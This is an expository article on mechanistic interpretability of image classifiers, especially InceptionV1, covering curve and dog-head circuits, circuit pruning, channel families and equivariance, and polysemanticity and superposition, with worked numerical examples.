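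Across several layers, there is no exact way to divide up the activation. Suppose two channels each contribute 30 to a third, which has a bias of −40 and therefore an activation of 20. Switching off either one lowers the sum to −10, which the ReLU sets to 0, so each appears to account for the whole 20. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues regard this kind of interaction as the main obstacle to understanding a network from its weights alone, because a ReLU's output can't be found without supplying an input.

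*Curve Detectors* treats the pre-ReLU value of 3b:379 as a linear function of the activations in mixed3a. This ignores the ReLU in the bottleneck between them, so the images that traced the channel's responses back to curves in photographs are based on an approximation.

### How InceptionV1 detects curves

InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) quotes a summary of how the mixed3b detectors form: Gabor filters lead to rough line detectors, which lead to lines and early curves, and these combine into the final curve detectors.

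The clearest step is from the early curve detectors of mixed3a to those of mixed3b. Olah and colleagues found that when two such detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights between them form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. For a detector of arches, the grid might look like this, again with invented numbers:

```
  0   1   2   1   0
  1   2   0   2   1
  2   0  -1   0   2
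  1  -1  -1  -1   1
  0   0   0   0   0
```

Each positive weight responds to a small curve tangent to the large one at that point. When the early detector's orientation differs slightly from the downstream detector's, the weights are often stronger on the side of the large curve that the early detector lines up with better. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve. The pattern rotates with the downstream detector's orientation, so the same explanation covers the whole family.

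*Curve Detectors* reports that the early detectors have "echoes", or weak responses to curves rotated by 180 degrees, but that those in mixed3b don't. Inhibition from opposite curves may also explain this difference. Suppose each early detector responds at 100 to its preferred curve and at 20 to the opposite one. A mixed3b detector gives a weight of 1 to the early detector that shares its orientation and −0.5 to the one with the opposite orientation. Its preferred curve then produces a total of 100 − 10 = 90, while the opposite curve produces 20 − 50 = −30, so the detector doesn't activate.

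*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) re-examined these channels using a method that learns groups of directions, and interprets the channels as jointly representing curve orientation. Some curve detectors have responses that repeat every 180 degrees. The paper interprets these detectors as responding to a component of the joint representation that completes two cycles as the curve turns through 360 degrees.

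The weights also help explain the comb-like lines in visualisations of 3b:379. Some conv2d2 channels detect a line with several smaller lines sticking out at right angles, and the network uses these channels to build the later curve detectors. Other conv2d2 channels respond to nested curves of increasing radius, which the researchers believe helps later detectors tolerate a wide range of sizes.

### Left-facing and right-facing dogs

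A more complex circuit, spread over four layers, detects dog heads. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, rather than simply responding to eyes, a snout and fur in any arrangement. The two pathways mirror each other through three layers and inhibit each other at every step. The network then combines them in channels that respond to heads facing either way.

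To see the effect of the inhibition, let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head at one place:

left = max(0, l − r)

right = max(0, r − l)

either = left + right

A clear left-facing head (l = 10, r = 0) gives 10, as does a clear right-facing one, but equally strong evidence for both gives 0. The real circuit is less tidy, but Olah and colleagues note that it behaves partly like an exclusive OR, which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Detectors for parts of the head also connect more directly to the later head detectors.

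The positions of the weights fit this account. Channels that detect a head with a neck are excited by a head only on the appropriate side. In the channels that combine the pathways, the excitatory regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend in different directions from the centre, so the snouts end up in the same place.

Olah (2020) reported in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about this work, that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals facing right. This is direct evidence that the network needs the channel to classify those animals, but it doesn't test the inhibition between the pathways. Testing that would require removing only the negative weights and checking whether ambiguous heads activate the later channels more.

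### What later channels use it for

The downstream weights provide another test of a description of what a channel detects. The curve detectors feed mainly into channels that detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces in three dimensions. A circle detector should have positive weights from each curve detector on the side of the circle where that arc belongs, and Olah and colleagues report that later channels use the curve detectors as expected. If 3b:379 detected clocks, it would be hard to explain why a spiral detector depends on it.

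How later layers use a channel can also change the best description of it. Some channels in mixed3a look like triangle detectors, and their weights combine lines in an arrangement consistent with this. But *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* reports that later channels often seem to use them just to detect several edges at once, or together with many other channels to detect convex boundaries. "Triangle detector" is a good description of what activates these channels, but it would be misleading about how the network uses them.

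This evidence is not completely independent, because the analyst also relies on visualisations and dataset examples to identify the downstream channels. It is also much weaker when channels are polysemantic. If two connected channels each have five meanings, a single grid of weights covers 25 possible connections between their meanings, which the analyst can't consider separately. This problem arises with the car feature that InceptionV1 spreads over dog detectors.

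### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The strongest test of the curve circuit was rebuilding it from its description. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers wrote an artificial network from scratch, without training it, using the main ideas they had found in InceptionV1's weights. Olah describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of channels over five layers, ending with curve detectors. The network had around 50,000 weights.

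This is a demanding test because a network won't work if a necessary step is missing, whereas the same gap in a verbal explanation can go unnoticed. The circuit's symmetry made the test manageable, since one rule for placing weights, applied at different angles, produces a family of detectors.

The researchers compared the two networks by showing them drawn curves. The artificial detectors responded approximately as the natural ones did across a range of radii and orientations, but they were less tolerant of different colours and textures. The core algorithm is therefore enough to detect clean curves much as InceptionV1 does, but the trained network must contain more than this algorithm, and some of its smaller weights may account for the difference.

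### Small weights and chosen examples

Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second algorithm in the curve detectors' weights, but acknowledged that they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. Such weights can add up. If the 20 strongest upstream channels contribute 5 each and the other 236 contribute 0.5 each, the strong channels contribute 100 in total and the weak ones 118. In a real channel, positive and negative contributions would partly cancel, by an amount that could vary from image to image.

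Voss and colleagues did not know how much of the explanation lay in these weights, but thought polysemantic channels gave reason to suspect it could be a lot. They sometimes summarised many weights with a few factors instead of selecting the largest weights. Two factors, one for fine texture and one for coarse, accounted for much of the input to six of the texture-boundary detectors in mixed3a. But a factor can be polysemantic too. For an object-boundary detector, the basic version of this method puts fine-to-coarse and coarse-to-fine transitions into the same factor, although the network detects them separately.

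The published circuits are also a selected group. In 2020, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. The curve and dog-head circuits come from this better-understood group. Mixed3b also contains many channels that detect neither simple shapes nor specific objects, and there is little reason to expect their circuits to be as clear.

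### Pruning everything a channel doesn't need

An automatic method can be applied to any channel, including those no analyst would choose. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, looked for the smallest part of a network that still produces a given channel's activations. They removed whole grids of weights and did not retrain the rest, so everything left was already in the original network.

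Their preferred method scores each grid as follows:

score = mean, over all positions, of |a × gradient of the target with respect to a|

Here a is the output of one grid at one position, before the network adds the outputs of the other grids. For the last step before the target channel, the score measures the size of the contribution. For earlier steps, the gradient estimates how much of each contribution reaches the target. The method sums each grid's scores over many images and keeps the grids with the highest totals.

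Hamblin and colleagues tested 60 channels in each of several networks, including AlexNet and InceptionV1, with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They calculated the correlation between each channel's original activations and those of its circuit on these photographs. Using gradient-based scores to choose what to keep preserved the activations better than keeping the largest weights. Some channels' activations were still preserved after 99.9% of their grids were removed, while others deteriorated much earlier.

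Channel 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer was one of the most compressible. It depended on 12,864 grids, but a circuit with only 13 produced activations that correlated highly with the channel's own. The channel's visualisation looked complicated, but the strongest path through the circuit detected little more than a magenta dot to the right of the centre.

A high correlation over 2,000 photographs doesn't guarantee that the circuit is complete. If the channel has another function that matters in only two of those photographs, a circuit could lose that function with little effect on the score. The researchers also used the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit that reversed the order of the activations would score as well as one that preserved it.

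### Following one image through the network

Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from an image instead of a target channel. They take the channels whose activation for that image is in the top 1% across the dataset and trace each one forwards. A connection to a channel in the next layer has to pass two tests:

- **Sensitivity:** The program sets the upstream channel to zero and measures how far each downstream activation falls. It divides each fall by the total for the layer and keeps unusually large values.
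- **Shared images:** The program compares the photographs that activate the two channels most strongly. The overlap has to be above the average for the layer.

For example, if zeroing a channel lowers three downstream activations by 6, 3 and 1, their sensitivity scores are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The program repeats the process from every channel it adds until it finds no more connections. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the program found 17 circuits in ResNet50, including ones that the researchers associated with sky, flags and a clock.

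To test the circuits, they removed all the channels in them and measured the class scores before conversion to probabilities. For ResNet50, the average score over 100 images fell from 17.17 to 6.41. Removing the same number of channels from outside the circuits lowered it only to 16.12, and removing random channels lowered it to 15.66. The circuits clearly contain channels that matter for these images. But this would be true of any good selection of important channels, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the connections between them are right.

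The method also sets all negative sensitivity scores to zero, so it leaves out inhibition. It could show that early curve detectors excite later ones with a similar orientation, but it would miss the negative weights from detectors of opposite curves and the inhibition between detectors of left-facing and right-facing dog heads.

### Circuits for whole classes

Several recent studies extract circuits for output units. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, used AlexNet and measured success with circuit substitution accuracy, or CSA. For the husky unit, they replace its normal score with the pruned circuit's score and leave the other 999 class scores unchanged. Then:

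CSA = share of husky images classified as huskies − share of other images classified as huskies

Pruning can shift a unit's overall level, so they also adjust its bias to maximise the CSA. They chose the circuits with 20 images per class and tested them on 30 new ones. With a strict limit on how far the CSA could fall, the circuits kept roughly half the connections on average and scored 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the full network.

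*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) reported much smaller circuits, in which a median of 5.0% of connections was enough for 85% of the original CSA. Circuit size evidently depends heavily on how much loss one accepts and on the pruning order.

They also found that moderate pruning improved the score. The median CSA peaked at 188% of the original, with 13.3% of connections left. They suggested that inhibition in the full network settles competition between pathways, and that pruning removes some of this interference. If so, the pruned circuit detects huskies better than the original unit does, but reproduces that unit's behaviour less accurately.

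The way CSA is calculated may explain part of the increase. Suppose a test set has 20 images from each of 1,000 classes. A circuit that recognises 18 of the 20 huskies but also labels 600 of the 19,980 other images as huskies gets a CSA of 90% − 3% = 87%, although only 18 of its 618 husky predictions are correct. If the bias was free to rise, pruned circuits could have gained many correct answers in this way, while the false positives lowered their score only slightly.

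Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) changed the group's method to protect inhibition in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*. They pruned positive and negative connections separately and used the loss in performance to decide how much to remove from each layer. Their 1,000 circuits, one per class, needed 6% of the network and were 2% more accurate than the unpruned network. The small difference suggests that these circuits stay closer to the original units, although they could make different mistakes while having similar accuracy.

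On average, the circuits kept about 93% of the weights in AlexNet's first layer but only 5.2% in the sixth, which is fully connected. In that sixth layer, the median connection belonged to three of the 1,000 circuits. The classes therefore share most of the early processing and very little of the late, which suggests that an early channel such as a curve detector is unlikely to be specific to one class.

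### Different images, different circuits

A circuit also depends on the images used to extract it. Hamblin and colleagues showed this for an AlexNet channel that detects concentric circles. They drew arcs of different sizes and orientations and extracted a circuit from one of them. This circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at the same orientation, but no longer to arcs at other orientations. A circuit extracted from an arc at another orientation shared less than 10% of its grids with the first. Drawn corners inhibited the channel, also through separate circuits for different angles.

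Each of these circuits is correct but explains only part of the channel's behaviour. Similarly, a circuit for 3b:379 extracted only from photographs of clocks could omit connections that matter for less regular curves.

The result can also depend on what replaces the removed parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that researchers often hold everything outside a circuit at zero or at its mean activation. Suppose an upstream channel has an activation close to 50 for every image and a weight of 0.4 into a downstream channel. Setting the upstream channel to zero lowers the downstream channel's weighted sum by about 20 and may keep that channel from activating, while setting the upstream channel to its mean changes almost nothing. The connection would seem essential with the first method and unnecessary with the second.

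Even a circuit that preserves performance may work differently from the full network. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* presents evidence of this for pruned language models. The drawn angles would make a good check for 3b:379, because a circuit that matched the channel on photographs but did not respond to the angles would be computing a different function.

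## Grouping channels into families

Mixed3b has ten curve detectors, each for a different orientation, and their weights follow the same pattern, rotated to different angles. Explaining one of them, such as 3b:379, therefore explains most of what the other nine do. Channels like these form a family, a set of channels in one layer that detect variants of the same thing. The variants may differ in orientation, colour or some other property. In InceptionV1's early layers, a dozen channels may share one description, so describing families saves a great deal of work. However, a family's description may be wrong for one of its members.

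### A catalogue of the first 1,056 channels

In 2020, the OpenAI group sorted the 1,056 channels of InceptionV1's first five layers into families by hand. The catalogue grew out of Olah's plan to spend at least a little time on every channel in the network. The researchers relied on visualisations, dataset examples and the weights connecting each channel to the layers before and after it. They studied some channels for months and many others for only a few minutes.

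| Layer | Example of a family | What its members detect |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | an edge with its bright side in a fixed direction |
| conv2d1 | complex Gabors | an edge, whichever side is bright |
| conv2d2 | line detectors | a single longer line |
| mixed3a | high-low frequency detectors | fine detail on one side, smooth or coarse patterns on the other |
| mixed3b | boundary detectors | the border between two objects, or between an object and its background |

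Channels in later families are built from channels in earlier ones. Gabor filters almost always come in pairs whose weights are negatives of each other. The edge filter worked through earlier, with its bias of −4, gives 20 for a patch that is bright on the right and 0 for the mirrored patch. With its weights negated and the same bias, it gives 0 for the first patch and 20 for the second. A conv2d1 channel that adds the two outputs gives 20 for both patches, so it detects a vertical edge whichever side is bright. In mixed3b, boundary detectors combine edges and colour changes with high-low frequency detectors.

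The researchers called their families ad hoc. They suspected that some were real, but regarded many others as categories of convenience or had little confidence in them. They also left open whether the same channels could be grouped better.

### Rotating the image

Joint tuning tests whether the members of a family detect the same thing. Olah and colleagues rotated photographs that activate one curve detector. As that detector's activation gradually fell, the activation of the detector for the next orientation rose, and this pattern continued around the full circle.

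Ten evenly spaced detectors would be 36 degrees apart. Suppose each has an activation of 100 at its preferred orientation and loses 2.5 for every degree away. As a curve turns from one detector's preferred orientation to the next, the first detector's activation falls from 100 to 10 and the second's rises from 10 to 100, with both at 55 halfway. The real family is less regular. It has two large gaps, and channels that respond to curves at two different orientations help to fill them.

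Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe this behaviour with a term from mathematics, equivariance:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

Here x is the image, f(x) is the list of the family's activations, and g is a rotation. On the left side of the equation, g turns the image, and on the right side it moves the activations along the list. If four curve detectors are each a quarter turn from the next and an image gives (80, 0, 0, 0), the image turned by 90 degrees should give (0, 80, 0, 0). Real families satisfy the equation only approximately, and some are missing an expected member.

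How far an analyst has to rotate the image depends on the feature. A line looks the same after a 180-degree rotation, so line detectors cover every orientation within 180 degrees, and some detectors of hatched textures do so within 90. Channels can also vary by colour. If a channel detects green on the left and purple on the right, either swapping the colours or rotating the image by 180 degrees gives purple on the left and green on the right.

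Rotated copies become less common in the middle layers, where mirrored pairs, such as detectors for dog snouts facing left and right, are frequent. Circle detectors come in many sizes, with the larger ones usually in later layers. Olah and colleagues also count some looser variants, such as detectors for short and long snouts. No simple transformation turns one of these into the other, so the test would need new pictures instead of rotated ones.

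High-low frequency detectors are a useful case because nobody had expected to find them. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) identified 15 in mixed3a. They drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, then varied the angle and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each channel responded to a limited range of angles, and together the 15 covered the full circle. In photographs, many of the strongest responses came from a sharp object against a blurred background. Others came from changes of texture within an object, such as the brushed metal and shiny screen of a music player, so these channels detect more than object boundaries.

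### Rotating the weights

Two channels could pass the rotation test but compute their responses in different ways. Comparing their weights can rule this out. In a true family, channels that stand in the same relation to each other should have the same weights:

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))

The upstream channel is a, the downstream channel is b, and T is a transformation such as a quarter turn. T(a) is the channel that detects a's feature after T is applied to it. When T is a rotation, the grid of weights must rotate too.

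The rule is easiest to see when the upstream channels ignore orientation, so that T(a) is just a. High-low frequency detectors get most of their input from two groups of such channels, one for fine texture and one for coarse. These invented grids show the weights from a fine-texture channel to two of the detectors:

```
fine detail on the left    fine detail at the top
  2   0  -2                  2   2   2
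  2   0  -2                  0   0   0
  2   0  -2                 -2  -2  -2
```

Rotating the left grid 90 degrees clockwise gives the right grid. The grids from a coarse-texture channel have the opposite signs. The network also uses such patterns in reverse to combine oriented channels into one that ignores orientation. For example, green-purple contrast detectors facing different directions around a point combine to detect a green centre with a purple surround.

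When both layers contain oriented channels, the weight between two channels depends on the angle between them. The weights from early to late curve detectors follow this rule. Olah and colleagues illustrated it with four early and four late detectors, each a quarter turn apart, but they chose these channels for their clean weights and even spacing, so the example is a best case.

Olah and colleagues also tested whether they could use their families to predict what another network would learn. They trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1, forcing half its channels to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half to ignore rotation. In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, the rotated sets included detectors for curves, boundaries, parting fur and divots, which are sharp curves that stick out. The design guaranteed rotated copies, but it didn't determine which features they would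 detect. Matching features by eye, they found that the network used the copies for many of the same features that InceptionV1 had copied without being forced to. The network's accuracy was abysmal, which they attributed to a lack of tuning.

Even in a family that passes both tests, one member may have slightly different connections or respond to one extra thing, and an analyst who studies only the family will miss that difference. Finding the families also takes a lot of work, because someone has to look through the channels.

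### Channels that are active together

A program can group channels by factorising their activations. It puts the activations in a table with a row for each position and a column for each channel, then approximates the table with a few groups:

activations ≈ strength of each group at each position × share of each channel in each group

In the usual version, non-negative matrix factorisation, no strength or share can be below zero, so groups can add to each other but never cancel. A small invented table shows the result:

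```
              fur   snout   wheel
position 1     10       5       0
position 2     20      10       0
position 3      0       0       8
```

Two groups reproduce it exactly. One contains the fur and snout channels in shares of 2 and 1, with strengths of 5, 10 and 0 at the three positions. The other contains only the wheel channel. The researchers who studied 3b:379 factorised the activations for many butterfly photographs in this way to find the channels that respond to butterflies in general.

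Groups of co-active channels differ from families. The fur and snout channels are grouped because dogs have both, but they detect different things. Members of a family may rarely be active at the same place. For example, an arch activates one curve detector and inhibits the detector for the opposite orientation, so grouping channels by shared activity will tend to separate the two. Co-active groups help show what the network detects at some part of an image, but finding families requires a different measure of similarity.

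Channels can be grouped by their weights. Factorising the weights that lead into the high-low frequency detectors gives the fine-texture and coarse-texture groups. Schubert and colleagues tested these groups on single-frequency patterns at many angles. The fine-texture group responded to high frequencies and the coarse-texture group to low ones, and the angle had little effect on either. InceptionV1 passes this information through a narrow bottleneck, which may make the division unusually clean, but the researchers found similar groups in networks without one. Some channels fit the groups less neatly, such as conv2d2:181, which seems to detect a contrast between textures but is used by the network much like an ordinary fine-texture detector.

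### Related channels in the same branch

InceptionV1's structure also helps show which channels belong together. The branches of an Inception module cannot exchange information until the module ends, and Voss and colleagues (2021) found in *Branch Specialization* that related channels are concentrated in one branch. In mixed3a, all nine detectors for a contrast between colour and black-and-white are in the branch with five-by-five filters, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 channels. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related channels are in the five-by-five branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 channels.

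If channels were distributed at random, the first result would have a probability below 1 in 100 million, and the second below 1 in 10²⁰. The researchers calculated these probabilities after noticing the pattern, which makes them weaker evidence, but they would still be small after a generous correction for this.

Voss and colleagues suggest that the pattern arises because training reinforces small initial differences between branches. If the first part of a branch happens to detect pieces of curves, the second part can use them to detect whole curves, which makes it more useful for the first part to detect the pieces well. Filter size might explain the pattern instead, since a five-by-five filter covers more of a curve than a smaller one does. Voss and colleagues argue against this because the five-by-five branch specialises in colour in mixed3a and in curves in mixed3b, even though the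 two layers contain similar features.

They also looked for the same division in layers without branches. They used the sizes of the weights between the first two layers to place channels with similar connections near each other. The main division was between colour and black-and-white, and the next seemed to be between high and low frequency. In AlexNet, whose first layers have two branches, colour and black-and-white features form in separate branches, and this happens again when the network is retrained. However, a branch is too broad to count as a family, because the curve branch in mixed3b also contains many detectors for boundaries, eyes and fur.

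### Learning families from transformed images

Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, built rotation into the grouping itself. A group crosscoder is a variant of a sparse autoencoder. It reads mixed3b's activations at one position of an image, as an ordinary autoencoder would, but has to predict the activations at the corresponding position in 32 versions of that image. These are 16 rotations of the original and 16 of its mirror image. With 480 channels, it turns 480 numbers into 15,360:

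features = ReLU(encoder weights × activations for the original + bias)

prediction = decoder weights × features + bias

Training also penalises active features, so the crosscoder explains each position with only a few features. Each learned feature has 32 blocks of decoder weights, which describe how activations in mixed3b change as the image rotates.

To compare two features, Gorton rearranges the blocks of one in every way that corresponds to a rotation or reflection, and keeps the best match:

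similarity of i and j = the maximum, over all transformations g, of cosine(feature i, g applied to feature j)

Suppose there are only four rotations and each block is a single number. An arch feature might be (1, 0, 0, 0), and the same feature rotated a quarter turn (0, 1, 0, 0). Their ordinary cosine similarity is 0, but shifting the second list one place to the left raises it to 1. The measure therefore groups the curve detectors that a search for shared activity would separate.

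On a two-dimensional map based on this measure, the features formed clusters that largely matched the families from the 2020 catalogue. One cluster ranged gradually from corners to rounded divots. The blocks also showed each feature's symmetry. A curve feature's blocks matched again only after a full turn, while a line feature's blocks matched after half a turn.

A map of features from an ordinary sparse autoencoder had much less distinct clusters. But Gorton made that map with ordinary cosine similarity, so some of the improvement may come from the new measure rather than the crosscoder. The method also groups learned directions, not channels, and it can find only families related by the transformations in its training data. Gorton suggests adding changes of size or hue, but the method still could not group detectors for long and short snouts.

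### The same families in other networks

In 2020, Olah and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence that other networks learn the same families, but that evidence included curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in networks trained on photographs of places.

Schubert and colleagues found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. In each network, the detectors covered the full circle of orientations. When the researchers factorised the weights in AlexNet, the ResNet and InceptionV3, they again found a fine-texture group and a coarse-texture group with nearly opposite weights. These weights are better evidence that the channels match across networks than similar pictures alone, because they suggest that the channels also compute their responses in the same way.

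According to *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026), a 2016 study was the first to test directly whether separately trained networks learn the same representations. It found that groups of units span similar sets of directions in different networks, but that the individual units differ. This could happen with a family of curve detectors, for example, if two networks each had ten detectors 36 degrees apart, with one set turned by 18 degrees relative to the other. Both sets would cover every orientation, but no channel in one would have an exact counterpart in the other.

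*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) searched for matching units across eight models, including classifiers, image generators and networks trained without labels. The generators supplied the images. For each pair of units, a program resized the activation maps to match and calculated their correlation over all positions in all images. It kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches. A set of images typically yielded about 50 shared concepts, including contours, hands and the colour red. This is few for networks with thousands of units, but the method needed no list of concepts, so it could find ones that nobody had thought to label.

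### When correlated channels differ

Two channels can be highly correlated without detecting the same feature. Olah and colleagues give the example of a detector for fur texture and one for dogs' bodies. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 95 show furry dogs and activate both channels equally. Five show fur rugs and activate only the fur detector, and five show hairless dogs and activate only the body detector. The correlation is about 0.94, even though the channels never activate together on rugs or hairless dogs.

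*Rosetta Neurons* gives a real example of this problem. Two matched units appeared to detect a dog's tongue, but in an image without a tongue, both were active where it would normally be, so they may respond to the surroundings of a tongue. To tell the difference, an analyst can test both channels on images that show one feature without the other, or check whether the same upstream features feed them through similar weights.

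### Larger models and other units of comparison

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, applied the matching method to vision transformers with up to 5 billion parameters. The number of matched units followed a power law:

matched units = c × (total units)^α

The exponent α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many matches, so the share of units that match falls to about 40% of its earlier value. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend, which suggests that the matches come from training. Matched units also became more selective in larger models, while the rest remained less selective.

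Dravid and colleagues attribute this to competition for a limited number of units. The most useful features each get their own unit, which is easy to match, and the others share units differently in each network. If the same holds for convolutional classifiers, the clearest families in InceptionV1 are the most likely to recur, and we can infer little from them about the rest of its channels.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared 162 models, 99 of them convolutional. They didn't match single units, because units in different models have no standard correspondence. Instead, they measured how similar each model's activations were for different photographs of objects, and extracted 50 dimensions per model from these similarities. They then scored how consistently each dimension recurred across models, with 0 for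 chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The highest score was 0.54. People could find no common theme in 78% of the least widely shared dimensions and 4% of the most widely shared, which supports the link between being shared and being easy to interpret. The main comparison used the layer just before the output, so it doesn't show whether early families such as curve detectors recur.

### A parallel in the mouse

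Neuroscientists already believed that some animals have curve-detecting cells. High-low frequency detectors were a better test, because some neuroscientists suggested in 2020 that animals might have them, before anyone had found any.

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026), Ding, Tran and colleagues reported neurons that resemble these channels. They recorded neurons in mice that were looking at photographs, then trained a convolutional network to predict the responses. They used the network to generate 20 images for each neuron that were as different from one another as possible but still activated the neuron strongly. When they showed these images to the mice, the neurons responded on average at 75% of the level produced by the single best generated image.

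For many neurons, the images had two parts. One could show almost any section of a certain texture, while the other had to show a fixed pattern. In 76.5% of the neurons analysed, the variable part had the finer detail. Tests on the model suggested that the neurons respond strongly to object boundaries where the level of detail changes. Ding and colleagues say that this behaviour closely parallels that of high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks.

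The match is not exact. In the model tests, about a fifth of the neurons preferred boundaries where orientation changed but frequency did not. The comparison also covers only what the cells respond to, whereas Schubert and colleagues could compare the weights of their artificial networks as well.

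## Telling whether a channel responds to unrelated things

An analyst can reuse one explanation for several channels in a family, but channel 4e:55 of InceptionV1 needs several explanations of its own because it responds to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Its visualisations show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and Olah and colleagues found no property that these share.

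The channel that responds to dog heads facing either way also covers several cases, but all of them are dog heads. Olah and colleagues call any channel that covers several cases "multifaceted", whether the cases are related or not.

The distinction matters most for reading weights. If 4e:55 has an activation of 20 and a weight of 0.5 into a later channel, it contributes 10 whether the image shows a cat or a car. If the later channel detects lorries, an analyst can guess that the weight is there for the car fronts and other weights cancel the contribution from cats. If the later channel is polysemantic too, the analyst has little basis for a guess, and adjusting the weight for one pair of meanings changes it for every other pair. A weight from the dog-head channel is easier to read, because the analyst doesn't need to know the pose.

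### More features than channels

*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines polysemanticity as one neuron encoding several features because the model has a limited number of neurons. This definition includes one explanation for polysemanticity, superposition. The best-known evidence for superposition is InceptionV1's car detectors.

The network detects cars with a single channel in mixed4c, then spreads the car feature over dog detectors in the next layer. Olah and colleagues argued that this mixing is in some sense deliberate. The network had already separated cars from dogs, so it can't have mixed them merely because they were hard to tell apart. The researchers suggested that sharing channels frees others for more important tasks.

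Later layers can still recover a shared feature if its partners rarely appear with it. In this invented example, two channels mainly detect two breeds of dog:

| Image | Poodle channel | Husky channel | max(0, sum − 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Husky | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Car | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Poodle and husky together | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A later channel that computes the last column detects cars, although no earlier channel does so alone. It fails when both breeds appear in the same place.

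With more channels, the interference from any one of them can be much smaller. A car direction spread equally over 100 channels has a weight of 0.1 on each, so a dog that raises one of those channels to 10 adds only 1 to the value of the car direction. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the number of channels.

To find out whether training produces this arrangement, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks with artificial features, so that they knew every feature in advance. Each network had to pass its features through a narrower hidden layer and then reconstruct them:

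hidden = W × features

output = ReLU(Wᵀ × hidden + bias)

Each column of W is the direction that stores one feature, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. With five features and two hidden neurons, the network stored only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were common. When features were rare, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, which formed a pentagon when it stored all five.

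Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work through an even smaller case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share one hidden neuron, which holds the first minus the second. A ReLU on the hidden value recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on its negative recovers the second. The only failure comes when both are present, because the hidden value is then 0 and both seem absent. If each feature is independently present with probability p, the expected squared error is:

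- **Sharing the neuron:** 2p²
- **Storing one feature and always reporting the other as absent:** p

At p = 0.01, sharing gives an error of 0.0002 instead of 0.01. The advantage disappears at p = 0.5.

The hidden neuron in this example can take negative values, but a channel after a ReLU can't, so a real layer has to distinguish features by combinations of channels, as in the dog example. The toy models show that training can produce superposition when features are rare and outnumber the neurons available to represent them, but they don't show how much superposition a trained classifier contains.

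### Sharing by accident

A channel can also come to respond to two unrelated features even when there are enough channels for every feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity. The weights are random before training, so one neuron may happen to be the best starting point for detecting both dogs and aeroplanes. Training can then strengthen its connections to both.

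The toy model includes a penalty on the total size of the activations, which creates competition between neurons. Training raises each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty lowers every weight by the same amount. Suppose a step adds 10% and then subtracts 0.02. A weight of 0.5 grows to 0.53, but a weight of 0.1 shrinks to 0.09. Over many steps, each feature comes to be represented by a single neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight for it.

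With n features and m neurons, any two features have a chance of 1/m of starting with the same best neuron. In about half of these collisions, the two weights have opposite signs, so the final ReLU can separate the features and both can stay. If the signs match, the features interfere and at least one of them loses the neuron. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, which gives:

expected polysemantic neurons ≈ n² / (4m)

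For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons when there are 256 neurons in total, and still predicts 4 when there are 4,096. *Incidental polysemanticity*, an earlier report on the same work, describes experiments over this range whose results fitted the prediction well.

The experiments never presented two features at once, so sharing a neuron with opposite signs had no downside. One reader of the report predicted that polysemanticity would drop sharply, perhaps to zero, if features often appeared together. The researchers agreed that this was worth testing, but thought that most unrelated features rarely appear together. The penalty used in the experiments is also uncommon in real classifiers, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

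Shi and colleagues describe another possible cause, in which the features' directions are perpendicular to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two features lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) in a layer with two neurons, each neuron responds to both features. This seems less likely in InceptionV1, where the ReLU biases training towards the channel axes.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

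Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. The list of things that activate 4e:55 is consistent with all of these causes, so we need other evidence to tell which are responsible.

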